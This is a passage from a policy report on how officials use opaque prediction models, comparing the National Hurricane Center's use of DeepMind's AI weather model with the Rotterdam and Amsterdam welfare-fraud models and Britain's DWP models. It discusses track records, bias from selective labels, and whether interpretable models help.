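Chemists can also often check a prediction against a known mechanism. Binding to proteins, for example, is a common cause of skin allergies, so if a model classes a substance known to do this as harmless to skin, the company has to explain the discrepancy. Nobody has an equally firm theory of why one person stays unemployed and another doesn't. The Portuguese-speaking job counsellors who distrusted their model's assessment of graduates could compare it only with their own experience.

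ECHA can show its staff the names and test results of similar chemicals, but a benefits office has to consider claimants' privacy before showing a caseworker the files of five similar people. It could instead report how often the model was right in, say, the 100 most similar past cases. This would protect privacy better, but the caseworker couldn't judge whether those people were similar in ways that matter.

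When a prediction isn't good enough, a chemicals regulator can ask for a laboratory test and wait for the result. A child-welfare call screener has only minutes to decide, and the closest equivalent to a test is an investigation, which burdens the family. REACH also requires the company to prove that the model applies to its chemical. A person flagged by a fraud model may not know that the model exists, so the agency itself would have to prove that the model applies to that person.

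## Hurricane forecasters and AI weather models

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) usually find out within five days whether a model's prediction was right, while a chemicals regulator who accepts a model's prediction may never find out. Every six hours during a storm, NHC forecasters publish a forecast of its position and maximum wind speed at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After each season, the Center compares these forecasts with the storms' actual positions and wind speeds and publishes the errors, along with those of the models its forecasters consulted.

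Since late June 2025, the guidance used by forecasters at the National Hurricane Center (NHC) has included AI weather models, which are trained on data and not fully understood even by their developers. The NHC is therefore a good place to test whether officials can use an opaque model well when they have a detailed record of its successes and failures.

### How an AI weather model works

A conventional "dynamical" model starts with the current state of the atmosphere and uses a supercomputer to solve physical equations for how air moves and exchanges heat. An AI model also starts with the current state but predicts what comes next from patterns in past weather.

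An AI weather model gets most of its training data from a reanalysis, which reconstructs decades of past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model. In training, the AI model takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment, predicts the state some hours later, and adjusts its weights to reduce the error. To make a forecast, it predicts the next six hours, then repeats the process using each prediction as the new starting point. A five-day forecast takes 20 such steps.

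The NHC uses a Google DeepMind model whose training data included historical records of nearly 5,000 storms. The team published the model in *Nature* in August 2026. According to the company's announcement, *WeatherNext* (2026), the model can produce a 15-day forecast in less than a minute. This makes it practical to run many slightly different forecasts, called an ensemble. If 150 of 1,000 forecasts predict hurricane-force winds in a town, forecasters can start from an estimated probability of 15%.

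The model divides the world into squares about 28 km across, which is very coarse for a storm whose strongest winds may circle within a few dozen kilometres of its centre. Scientists had thought that accurate forecasts of a storm's strength needed much finer detail, and DeepMind calls the reason for its model's success an open research question. The model is opaque because it is complex, even though the company has released its code and weights.

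### Combining models under a deadline

Forecasters have three hours to prepare each forecast, and some models are too slow. A run of the main American physics-based model that starts from conditions at noon finishes at about 4 pm, an hour after the official forecast goes out. Forecasters instead use the previous run, shifted so that its predicted noon position for the storm matches the actual one.

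Forecasters also use consensus aids, which combine several models. If a physics-based model places a storm 60 miles too far west and an AI model places it 40 miles too far east, the average is only 10 miles off. But if both are too far west, by 60 and 40 miles, the average is 50 miles off, which is worse than the AI model alone. An aid called HCCA gives more weight to models that have done well and corrects for their usual errors.

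In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that AI and physics-based models complement each other because they make different types of errors. They aren't fully independent, though, because the AI models learned from reconstructions of past weather that physics-based models helped produce.

Forecasters can depart from all of these aids. Dan Brown, head of the NHC's operations division, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs, so specialists judge which ones best capture a particular storm and blend them (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). Specialists also examine live aircraft and satellite data to determine the storm's current structure.

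### DeepMind's record against the official forecast

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the average 2025 errors of the official forecasts and the models on the same set of cases.

| | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, 24 hours ahead (nautical miles) | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
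| Position, 72 hours ahead | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| Position, 120 hours ahead | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |
| Wind speed, 24 hours ahead (knots) | 9.3 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| Wind speed, 72 hours ahead | 14.6 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Wind speed, 120 hours ahead | 20.4 | 21.9 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

DeepMind's model was generally better at predicting where storms would go, while the forecasters were as good or better at predicting wind speed. But some seasons have easier storms than others, so the NHC also calculates skill, which compares each error with that of a simple baseline:

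skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for position uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the behaviour of past storms, not current atmospheric conditions. In the Atlantic, its average error at 72 hours was 293.5 nautical miles. DeepMind's was 66.5, which gives a skill of 100 × (293.5 − 66.5)/293.5 = 77%, compared with 72% for the official forecast. A model with negative skill has a larger average error than the baseline.

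The 2025 figures come from only a few storms. The Atlantic comparison at 120 hours covers 59 forecasts, many of them successive forecasts of the same storm, so DeepMind's slightly larger error there means little. Anyone who picks the best of a dozen models after the season could also easily mistake luck for ability.

The 2026 season makes luck a less likely explanation. In WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports that DeepMind's five-day position errors up to 6 September were as much as 30% lower than the official forecast's. DeepMind roughly matched the official forecast on wind speed, where HCCA was the most accurate.

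Some of the people who keep these records also worked on the model. DeepMind lists Cangialosi and Martinez as co-authors on its *Nature* paper, along with James Franklin, the former NHC branch chief who supplied Lowry's figures. Their involvement could bias them in the model's favour, but the forecasts and the storms' positions are public, so sceptics can repeat the calculation. Nobody outside DWP can check the Universal Credit Advances model in this way.

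### Should forecasters just copy the model?

In 2025, DeepMind's track forecasts had a smaller average error than the official forecast at most forecast times. Hogsett urges the public to rely on the official forecast, saying it is more skilful and consistent than any individual model, but these results don't support the claim about skill for storm position. Forecasters couldn't have known at the start of 2025 how well DeepMind's model would do, and caution about a new model was sensible. By 2026 they had a season of results, and the NHC had added the model to some of its consensus aids, but the official forecast was still less accurate.

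The NHC also values consistency, since a county can't keep starting and cancelling an evacuation. When a model's track suddenly shifts, forecasters usually move their forecast only part of the way toward the new track until later runs confirm the change. Lowry writes that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency.

Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the western Hawaiian islands in September 2026, shows why that might be worthwhile. DeepMind had the lowest average error of any model and also beat the official forecast. But its predictions jumped around before settling on a track further east, while the official forecast moved east gradually. Franklin thought the official forecast had found the right track sooner.

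It isn't clear how much of DeepMind's advantage the forecasters gave up for consistency and how much they lost by giving the model too little weight. The NHC could test this by averaging DeepMind's last few forecasts for the same moment. If the average were as steady as the official forecast and still more accurate, forecasters should probably follow the model more closely.

Forecasters have a stronger case for departing from models when a storm might strengthen very quickly. The NHC defines rapid intensification as a rise in maximum winds of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues scored predictions of it for 2023–25 by dividing the number of correct predictions by the number of times it was predicted, happened or both. Forecasters scored higher than the models in the comparison. But DeepMind's model was available for only part of the last season, so the result doesn't establish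 that forecasters could beat that model.

### Removing the strongest storms from training

Good average accuracy can hide a model's failures on storms unlike any in its training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this by withholding strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an earlier AI weather model. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event that is absent from the historical record.

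The researchers measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They trained one version of the model on weather from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data without any moment when pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed nearly all storms of Category 3 to 5, the three strongest categories. For a third version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms, to check whether any failure was due to having less data. They removed strong storms only in the North Atlantic for a fourth version and only in the western Pacific for a fifth. They trained each version five times from different random starting points.

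They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 mph in a day. The two versions trained on strong storms from every region predicted this fairly well, though about a day late. The version trained without any strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken at first and then recover slowly to about Category 3. The results for all 20 storms were similar. When the researchers started this version's forecasts from a storm that was already stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken towards the strengths found in that data.

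A forecaster would have had little warning of this failure. The model predicted ordinary weather, weaker storms and even the tracks of the strongest storms about as accurately as the version with full training data. A simple range check on pressure might not have helped, because winter storms outside the tropics often have pressures below 988 hectopascals, and the model had trained on plenty of those. It didn't learn about hurricanes from them, because hurricanes get their energy differently.

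Training on strong hurricanes from another ocean helped. Model versions trained without strong storms from one ocean still predicted that all the Category 5 storms tested there would intensify, and many of their forecasts reached Category 5 pressures. However, they were generally worse than the model trained on the full data. For a forecaster, whether the training data includes a storm this strong from the same ocean may therefore matter less than whether it includes one that works the same way, from any ocean.

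Checking the forecasts against physics would not have exposed the bad model. In a mature hurricane, the inward push from the pressure difference roughly balances the outward effects of the rotating wind and the Earth's rotation:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here g is gravitational acceleration, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the wind speed around the centre, and f depends on latitude. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from both the version trained without strong storms and the version trained on the full data broke this rule. The fully trained version still predicted Category 5 storms fairly well, so a forecaster who rejected every forecast that broke the rule would have rejected useful ones too.

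### Newer models and recent storms

Sun and colleagues expected their findings to apply to other AI models, but they tested only FourCastNet. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) examined newer models on 178 hurricane-strength cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025, a DeepMind ensemble gave the storm's actual location a higher probability than the leading European physics-based ensemble did. Its average advantage in logarithmic score was 0.93, which corresponds to about 2.5 times the probability density at that location (e^0.93 ≈ 2.5).

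The newer models still underestimated the strongest winds, and their ensembles sometimes misrepresented uncertainty. But they reproduced the relationship between wind and pressure quite well, with stronger winds generally accompanying lower pressures. This is encouraging, but it doesn't contradict the earlier experiment, because these models' training data still included the strong storms. Chalumeau and colleagues also cite 2026 research by Zhang and others, who found physics-based models better at forecasting record-breaking weather.

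Hurricane Melissa, in October 2025, was the strongest storm ever to hit Jamaica, according to Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025). DeepMind's model predicted its rapid intensification and its landfall there. Slides from NOAA, the NHC's parent agency, rank the model as the best for Melissa's track and describe it as comparable to or slightly better than the official forecast. Four days before landfall, the official forecast put the storm within 11 nautical miles of its actual position.

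Hurricane Melissa was unprecedented for Jamaica, but comparable storms had occurred elsewhere, and DeepMind had trained its model on storms from every ocean. The model's success with Melissa fits the finding that AI models can learn from similar storms in other regions, but it doesn't show that they can predict a storm stronger than any on record.

Hurricane Isaias, in October 2026, tested a different ability, forecasting a storm's track. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first predicted Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the outset. Isaias came ashore as a Category 2 storm, so it provides little evidence about forecasts of extreme strength.

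A storm can also be unusual because of its path. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an older AI model, predicted typhoon tracks better than conventional models overall between 2020 and 2024 but did worse on rare tracks with sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

### What forecasters want to know

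Hogsett describes a trial period in which NHC staff learn how a new model performs in different situations before they rely on it. He also wants forecasters to understand why a model gave a particular answer, and thinks this may take a few years of research. So far, forecasters have used DeepMind's model successfully without such explanations.

An explanation could still be useful when a model's track suddenly moves 100 miles. Forecasters would like to know whether the model has responded to an important new observation or the next run will move the track back. But the Portuguese-speaking job counsellors made worse decisions when an explanation conflicted with their beliefs, so the NHC should test explanations on past storms before forecasters use them under pressure.

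Knowing how developers built a model has already helped explain its errors. An AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted storm tracks well in 2025 but was worse than a simple baseline at predicting wind speed. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent tendency among AI models to underestimate storms' strength. One likely reason is that the reanalysis used in training understates the strongest winds, so a model that reproduced it perfectly would still underestimate them.

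A forecaster who knows that the model underestimates wind speeds can adjust its estimate upwards. In August 2026, the European Centre introduced a correction that cut its model's errors in storm strength to a third of their previous size in tests on 2025 storms. The correction applied only to the single forecast, so forecasters who used the Centre's AI ensemble still had to adjust for its weak winds themselves.

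Forecasters also need a model's output to arrive on time. Output from some AI models was not reliably on time in 2025, and DeepMind's model was unavailable for the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific.

### Is a good record enough?

In 2018, the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued that people can be justified in trusting a computer model they can't inspect if they have good reasons to think it reliable. Their position, called computational reliabilism, builds on an older theory of knowledge in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They were writing about scientific simulations, which run millions of calculations that no person can follow even when the equations are known.

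In their view, reasons to trust a model can include tests, checks that its results hold up when the assumptions change, its past successes and failures, and expert judgement. The NHC has much of this evidence for DeepMind's model. In 2025 alone, it issued 538 official forecasts in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, and it could check most of them at several lead times. It learns what happened to every storm, whatever it forecast, whereas a welfare office usually learns about fraud only among the people it investigates. The results also show where a model is weak, for instance on wind speed in the eastern Pacific.

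This seems reason enough to use the model for ordinary storm tracks. Forecasters who demanded an explanation first would have ignored the best available track forecasts for two seasons. But a model's reliability depends on the group of storms used to measure it. Melissa was an Atlantic storm, a Category 5 storm, and a rapidly intensifying storm approaching a mountainous island, and a model could have a different success rate for each group. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right group the generality problem.

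The most relevant group of storms is often very small. The Atlantic had only three Category 5 hurricanes in 2025, even though that was the second-highest total on record. A model that forecast all three well could still be unreliable. Even if each storm were an independent test, a model that fails on 63% of such storms would have about a 5% chance of getting all three right (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). By the same standard, 20 successes in a row would rule out only failure rates above about 14%. Forecasters therefore have good reason to keep consulting physics-based models for the rarest storms, even if those models are less accurate on average.

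A model's track record also becomes less useful when the model is updated, because forecasters can't assume that the new version has kept its predecessor's strengths. DeepMind increased its ensemble from 50 forecasts to 1,000 between the 2025 and 2026 seasons, and by September 2026 its public website was showing an experimental successor, WeatherNext 3. Developers can test a new version on past storms, but only on those it did not train on, which is why Chalumeau and colleagues used years after each model's training period.

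A model's record is harder to interpret when officials' decisions affect the outcomes it predicts. Warnings and evacuations don't change a hurricane's path, so the National Hurricane Center can compare the predicted track with the real one. Forecasts are, however, more accurate while US coastal warnings are in force, probably because more aircraft are then measuring the storm.

Helping a job seeker or investigating a family, by contrast, can change the outcome the model predicted. Hurricane forecasters would have the same problem if they predicted deaths. Suppose they forecast 200 deaths in a town, almost everyone leaves, and two people die. The forecast would count as a large error, and a model retrained on that result might predict too few deaths for the next similar storm.

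## Welfare-fraud models opened to inspection in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

The Dutch cities of Rotterdam and Amsterdam show how much officials can gain when very little about a model is secret. In 2023, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published a detailed account of a model that Rotterdam had used to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. They had the model, the code that built it and its training data, which was far more information than judges in Wisconsin or call screeners in Allegheny County had about the models they used. Amsterdam later built a fraud model that was simple enough for people to read, and dropped it after a trial.

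### What Rotterdam handed over

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a machine-learning model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to give each of them a risk score between 0 and 1. The city investigated around 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. Some only had to send in documents such as bank statements, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

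Braun, Constantaras and colleagues asked dozens of cities for their welfare-fraud models, and only Rotterdam gave them the model file (*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, 2023). The city refused to release the training data and sent charts of each input instead, but the file behind the charts accidentally contained the real records, without names.

Because the journalists had the model, they could test the effect of gender directly. They made two copies of the data, set everyone in one to female and everyone in the other to male, and scored both. Being female raised the average score by almost 0.02. Women's actual scores were only 0.01 higher than men's on average, because other differences between the two groups partly offset the effect. Anyone who had seen only the actual scores would have underestimated the effect by about half.

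Parents showed the opposite pattern. They were over-represented among the riskiest tenth by a factor of about 1.7, but when the journalists changed the data to make everyone a parent of one child, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the difference came from other characteristics that parents tend to share.

These tests show how the model treated people, but not whether it was right about them. The most important gap in Rotterdam's otherwise remarkable disclosure was the outcomes of past investigations, which the city withheld. Without them, the journalists couldn't check whether the women the model flagged had broken the rules more or less often than the men it flagged.

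The city did share its own performance tests, in which the model did 50% better than random selection. Random checks found a breach of the rules in about 21% of cases. At a rate 50% higher, 1,000 investigations would uncover about 315 breaches instead of 210, and 685 people would be investigated for nothing. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh if it really found 105 more breaches per 1,000 investigations, but that is a small gain for a system this intrusive.

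### How 500 trees produce one score

Rotterdam's model uses 315 inputs and 500 decision trees. Each tree is a series of up to nine questions about a person, and the answers lead to a number. The city trained the trees on roughly 12,700 past investigations, judging by the age shares that Braun and colleagues report.

This example uses three invented trees to show how the numbers add up for a 28-year-old mother who shares her home. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, so her score starts at 50%, or 0 on the log-odds scale used in the earlier fraud example.

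| Tree | Questions and her answers | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 35? Yes | +0.12 |
| 2 | Missed an appointment? No. Shares her home? Yes | +0.05 |
| 3 | Under 35? Yes. Has children? Yes. Passed the Dutch-language requirement? Yes | −0.03 |

The total is 0.14, which converts to a score of 1/(1 + e^(−0.14)), or 53.5%.

The software uses a method called gradient boosting, which builds the trees one after another, each to correct the errors of those before it. Suppose this woman is in the training data and investigators found a breach. Her recorded outcome is 1 and her score so far is 0.535, so the error is 0.465. The software calculates this error for everyone, then fits the fourth tree to predict it. The new tree raises scores for people similar to those the first three underrated and lowers them for people similar to those they overrated. Usually the software adds only a small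 part of each correction, so it needs hundreds of trees.

### Why reading the trees gives no reason

A patient investigator could follow one person through all 500 trees, since each question is easy to understand, but would end up with 500 small numbers, many of which cancel out. Age could appear in hundreds of trees, with different cutoffs and alongside different inputs. In the third tree above, the −0.03 results from the combination of being young, having children and passing the language requirement, and there is no correct way to divide it among them.

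Braun and colleagues found combinations like this in the real model. Being a woman added 0.022 to the average score of people without children and 0.018 to that of people with children. With 315 inputs, there are 49,455 possible pairs to check, not counting combinations of three.

Some inputs would puzzle an investigator even on their own. Many recipients had the language code 0, which Rotterdam admitted it didn't understand, and they were over-represented among the high scores. People with weak Dutch were also less likely to have a caseworker's comment in fields such as "attitude", and the missing comments slightly raised the score for one type of person the journalists tested.

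Even a perfect explanation of the score would leave out what an investigator most needs to know, which is the kind of breach to look for. The city trained the model to predict any breach, from undeclared income to a change in living arrangements, even if it was an honest mistake. The training data recorded only "yes fraud" or "no fraud", so an investigator cannot learn from the model's decision trees whether to examine the woman's bank account or ask who lives with her.

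### What the investigators knew

The model gave no reasons for its scores. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how the city had organised the work. One team, which had some power to remove names, selected people for re-examination, and another team investigated them. The city did not tell recipients that a model had picked them, and it is unclear whether it told the investigators. In 2019 the model accounted for 22% of investigations. Others came from random selection, tips and themed checks, so an investigator couldn't assume that a name had come from the model.

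Buszydlik and colleagues then asked which problems a good explanation could have solved. They identified five hazards and assumed that explanations would be accurate and meaningful, which the Swedish and Portuguese-speaking counsellors' lists often weren't.

| Hazard | Could explanations reduce it? |
|---|---|
| The city uses biased or irrelevant data | Not enough, because deciding which inputs are acceptable takes human judgement |
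| Staff can't interpret or challenge the results | Yes |
| The city doesn't say how it selected people | No, it has to disclose this itself |
| Recipients find it hard to complain | Yes, if they learn what they could change |
| The city investigates the same people repeatedly | No, it needs a rule against this |

A woman cleared by investigators still has the same age, household and language record, so she will probably get another high score next year. Explaining the score wouldn't help her, because the explanation would be the same every year, but a rule that exempts people for a while after a clean investigation would.

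Buszydlik and colleagues tried a standard method for finding changes to a person's record that would have led to a better result. Some of its suggestions required changing as many as 70 inputs, which made them useless as advice. The researchers also note that a logistic regression with 315 inputs would be almost as hard to understand as the decision trees.

The list of hazards depends on the researchers' judgement, and they worked entirely from documents because Rotterdam declined an interview. Another team might have found a different number of hazards or judged a different number fixable. But the researchers' claim that explanations could not fix some of the hazards is convincing, since each of those arose from something the city did before or after the model ran.

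They want investigators to know how each person was selected, so that they can spot bad selections. But for Universal Credit advances, DWP hides the model's role from its staff to keep their judgement independent. An agency could probably get both benefits by telling investigators how a person was selected after they have reached a conclusion. Staff would then notice if the model kept selecting the same type of blameless person.

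### Fraud that nobody looked for

Rotterdam knew whether someone had broken the rules only if it had investigated them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The outcome, or label, exists only for cases that someone selected, often for reasons related to the outcome itself, so the training data can differ greatly from the caseload.

In Rotterdam, about half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the random checks. The city had combined random checks with anonymous tips and themed investigations, such as checks on all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Braun and colleagues suggest how tips alone could mislead a model, which the invented numbers below illustrate. In this example, women and men break the rules equally often, but neighbours report women more.

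| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Recipients who have broken a rule | 1,000 (20%) | 1,000 (20%) |
| Investigated after a tip | 400 | 100 |
| Breaches found after a tip (60%) | 240 | 60 |
| Investigated at random | 100 | 400 |
| Breaches found at random (20%) | 20 | 80 |
| Breach rate in the training data | 260 of 500 (52%) | 140 of 500 (28%) |

A model trained on these 1,000 investigations will predict that women are almost twice as likely to break the rules, even though every record is accurate and no investigator has treated anybody unfairly. The usual test on held-out cases won't reveal the problem, because those cases come from the same investigations and have the same breach rates of 52% and 28%. If the city then investigates women just because they are women, it will find breaches in 20% of them, the same rate as among men.

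If the trees were published, a reader would see that being female raises the score but couldn't tell whether the pattern came from women's behaviour or from their neighbours' tips. The table's lower rows would reveal this mistake because they separate the random checks from the tips. Rotterdam's random checks were mixed in with the rest of the training data, and the journalists couldn't tell which they were.

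Selective labels also inflate the scores. Suppose half the people in the training data had broken a rule, and the model gives someone a score of 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. In the real caseload only 21% have broken a rule, so the person's odds fall to 1.5 × 21/79, or about 0.40, which is a probability of 29%. This correction assumes that the training data had too many rule-breakers but was otherwise typical. It lowers every score without changing the order, so it would matter little to a city that investigates the top 1,000 but a lot to an investigator who reads 60% as "probably guilty".

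The training data included especially few young people. People under 27 made up about 7% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative sample would have included about 880 of them, but the actual sample had 52. Yet age was the most important input, nearly three times as important as the next one, and younger people got higher scores.

That fact would have been more useful to an investigator than all 500 trees, and it would have fit on one line of the screen. Journalists discovered it only after the city had stopped using the model.

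Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021. The city says its own checks had found bias it couldn't remove, even after four changes to the model's inputs. WIRED's report, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, gives more credit to outside auditors, who found that citizens couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data could bias the results. The city had also written code to test whether the model flagged some groups too often, but confirmed to the journalists that the code was never used.

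### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model that picked out new welfare applications for closer investigation. It had 15 inputs, compared with 315 in Rotterdam's model. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city trained it on historical data and analysed it for bias before the pilot. A citizen council also advised on its design and use (Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, *Slimme Check*, 2024).

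The city chose a type of model called an explainable boosting machine. Like Rotterdam's, it consists of many small trees that correct each other's errors, but most of them use only one input. All the trees that use, say, the number of earlier applications can therefore be added together into a single curve. The score before conversion to a probability is

score = starting value + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

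where each f is one of these curves. Some versions also include a few curves for pairs of inputs. An official can look up the applicant's position on each curve and get 15 numbers that add up to the score exactly. LIME can only approximate this for a neural network. There is no argument about how to divide the credit, because without the pair curves no number depends on two inputs at once.

Before the pilot, the city reported in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, including age, nationality and country of birth. It also stated that the model could judge better than a member of staff which applications were worth investigating.

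The pilot on live applications did not confirm this. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model and data on how it had evaluated real applicants. Their 2025 investigation, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, reports that the city found the system "still not fair and effective". The city had revised an early version after testing showed bias, mainly against applicants from migrant backgrounds. The revised version didn't use gender as an input, but in the pilot it was biased against women, among others, and the city scrapped it.

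It is not clear why the tests on old cases were so misleading, but selective labels are a plausible reason. The old data could contain findings only for applications that staff had chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered ordinary new ones. Correcting a bias measured in the first group may not correct it in the second, and can create a new bias.

Being able to read the model did not reveal the bias in advance. Officials could see from the 15 curves that the model contained nothing absurd, such as a mysterious language code, but Amsterdam learned about the bias by counting who was wrongly flagged. It would have had to do the same with Rotterdam's 500-tree model.

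Amsterdam deserves credit for piloting Smart Check and accepting the result, but dropping it didn't make the welfare office fair. Staff still had to decide which applications to investigate, and the city's own analysis had suggested that they also treated groups unequally. Researchers can't measure how sex affects caseworkers' decisions by having them assess the same 12,700 people twice, once as women and once as men.

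### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Amsterdam's choice of model follows advice from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she argued that agencies shouldn't use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs as well, and that such an interpretable model usually exists.

Part of her argument concerns explanations like Sweden's list of factors. If an explanation always matched the model, it would be a readable version of the model, and the agency could use the explanation in place of the model. If it matches only 90% of the time, an official can't rely on it, because they can't tell which cases are in the other 10%.

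She also rejects the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. Her claim applies to data with a moderate number of meaningful inputs, such as age and number of arrests, and not to photographs. Her example is a short list of rules that uses only age, sex and earlier offences and predicts rearrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS. More generally, she argues that many different models often fit such data almost equally well, and a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. A drawback is that models that fit almost equally well can disagree about the same applicant, as the two university admissions models often did.

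The evidence from government mostly supports her on accuracy. Virginia's checklist for judges was almost as accurate as a far more complex model. One of the simpler models that Sweden's employment service tested was more accurate than the neural network it adopted. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), by Semenova, Chen and colleagues, including Rudin, offers an explanation. When outcomes are hard to predict because they depend partly on chance, complex models have few extra patterns to learn, and a larger number of simple models come close to the best accuracy. Fraud, reoffending and unemployment all seem to be hard to predict for this reason. Hurricanes are different, and no one has a readable model that tracks them as well as DeepMind's.

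Rudin's case is weaker if the aim is for officials to understand the model. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested this with models for two public-policy problems. People were asked to predict a model's output, name its most important input, and say how well they thought they understood it. Opaque models with explanations could be as understandable to them as models that experts call interpretable. The study found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which agrees with Rudin, but also no general advantage for interpretable models. One possible reason is that extra information about a model confused people, as it may have confused the volunteers who priced New York flats.

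An agency should probably still choose the readable model when accuracy is equal, because developers and auditors can find its faults more easily and caseworkers can give claimants the true reason for a score. But the agency shouldn't expect its caseworkers to make better decisions as a result, and a readable model trained on neighbours' tips would be as wrong about women as an opaque one.

### Whether disclosure helps people cheat

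DWP reasonably worries that details of its Advances model could help fraudsters. Someone who learns that a model flags new bank accounts can use an old one, and the model then catches only people who didn't know about the flag.

How much harm disclosure could do depends on the model's inputs. Rotterdam's five most important inputs included age, which nobody can change, and missed appointments. If disclosure led recipients to attend more appointments, the city would presumably welcome it. Another input was the number of people with whom a recipient shares costs. If sharing costs raises the score, disclosure gives people a reason to hide a housemate, which is one of the things the city is trying to detect. Another counted how often a recipient had contacted the city about income. If more contact raised the score, honest people might learn to report less.

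Rotterdam had already stopped using its model when it released it, so the release doesn't show how much people would cheat. The risk is probably greater for advances. DWP points out that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, and someone making a first claim supplies much of the information the department has about them. Organised groups could also submit many claims and see which ones get through, with or without a published list.

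An agency can disclose a lot about a model without helping anyone cheat. A fraudster can't use the number of people under 27 in the training data, the share of flagged cases in each age group that turned out to be wrong, or a table separating random checks from tips. The exact inputs, weights and cutoffs are risky to disclose, but officials seem to benefit least from those. The need to keep details from the public is therefore a weak reason not to tell caseworkers where a model is unreliable.

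### A new model for Universal Credit reviews

The DWP's trial of a model that selects existing Universal Credit claims for review raises the same questions. Researchers have warned that it could disadvantage some claimants, IBTimes UK reports. The review scheme, Targeted Case Review, already uses automation and data matching to choose claims, according to the Child Poverty Action Group's guide *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*. The department has assumed that about 30% of reviewed claims will be incorrect.

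Outsiders know very little about how well DWP's models work for different groups. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims learned models had referred for investigation each year, what proportion were upheld, and how the results varied by protected characteristic. In its reply, published by UK Parliament, DWP gave the denial of "direct" referrals mentioned earlier and none of these figures. That answer also wouldn't cover a model that refers claims for review, although the claimant still has to produce the documents.

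A similar distinction applies to an older DWP fraud algorithm. After pressing the department for three years, the campaign group Foxglove learned that caseworkers don't see the risk score and receive a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* concludes that the algorithm doesn't influence the outcome of a review. That seems right once a review has started, but the algorithm may still affect who gets reviewed. Caseworkers could receive a mix of scores even if high scorers were more likely to be selected.

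The benefits of such models can also be modest. Trendall reports that the Advances model directly saved less than £5 million over three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. That is at most about £700 per rejected request, before subtracting the cost of building the model and reviewing the honest claimants it flagged.

DWP is better placed than Rotterdam was to deal with selective labels. If it trains the new model only on past reviews, the model will learn from claims that earlier rules had picked out. But the department checks a random sample of Universal Credit claims to estimate fraud and error. The latest estimate, reported in the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), is that overpayments were 8.5% of spending on the benefit in 2025–26. DWP could run the model on the sampled claims and compare its flags with what the checks found, including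 for claims that no rule or tip would have selected. It could then tell reviewers how often the model is wrong about each kind of claimant without publishing the model's weights.

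## Language-model summaries for British caseworkers

Rotterdam's training data included too few young people, which the city could have discovered by counting its own records. An agency that uses a language model can't check this way, because the company that trained the model usually doesn't release the training text. Two British agencies, the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) and the Home Office, now give caseworkers summaries written by language models. The summaries don't make recommendations, but they affect which facts a caseworker sees first and which they may overlook.

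### A summary for every barring referral

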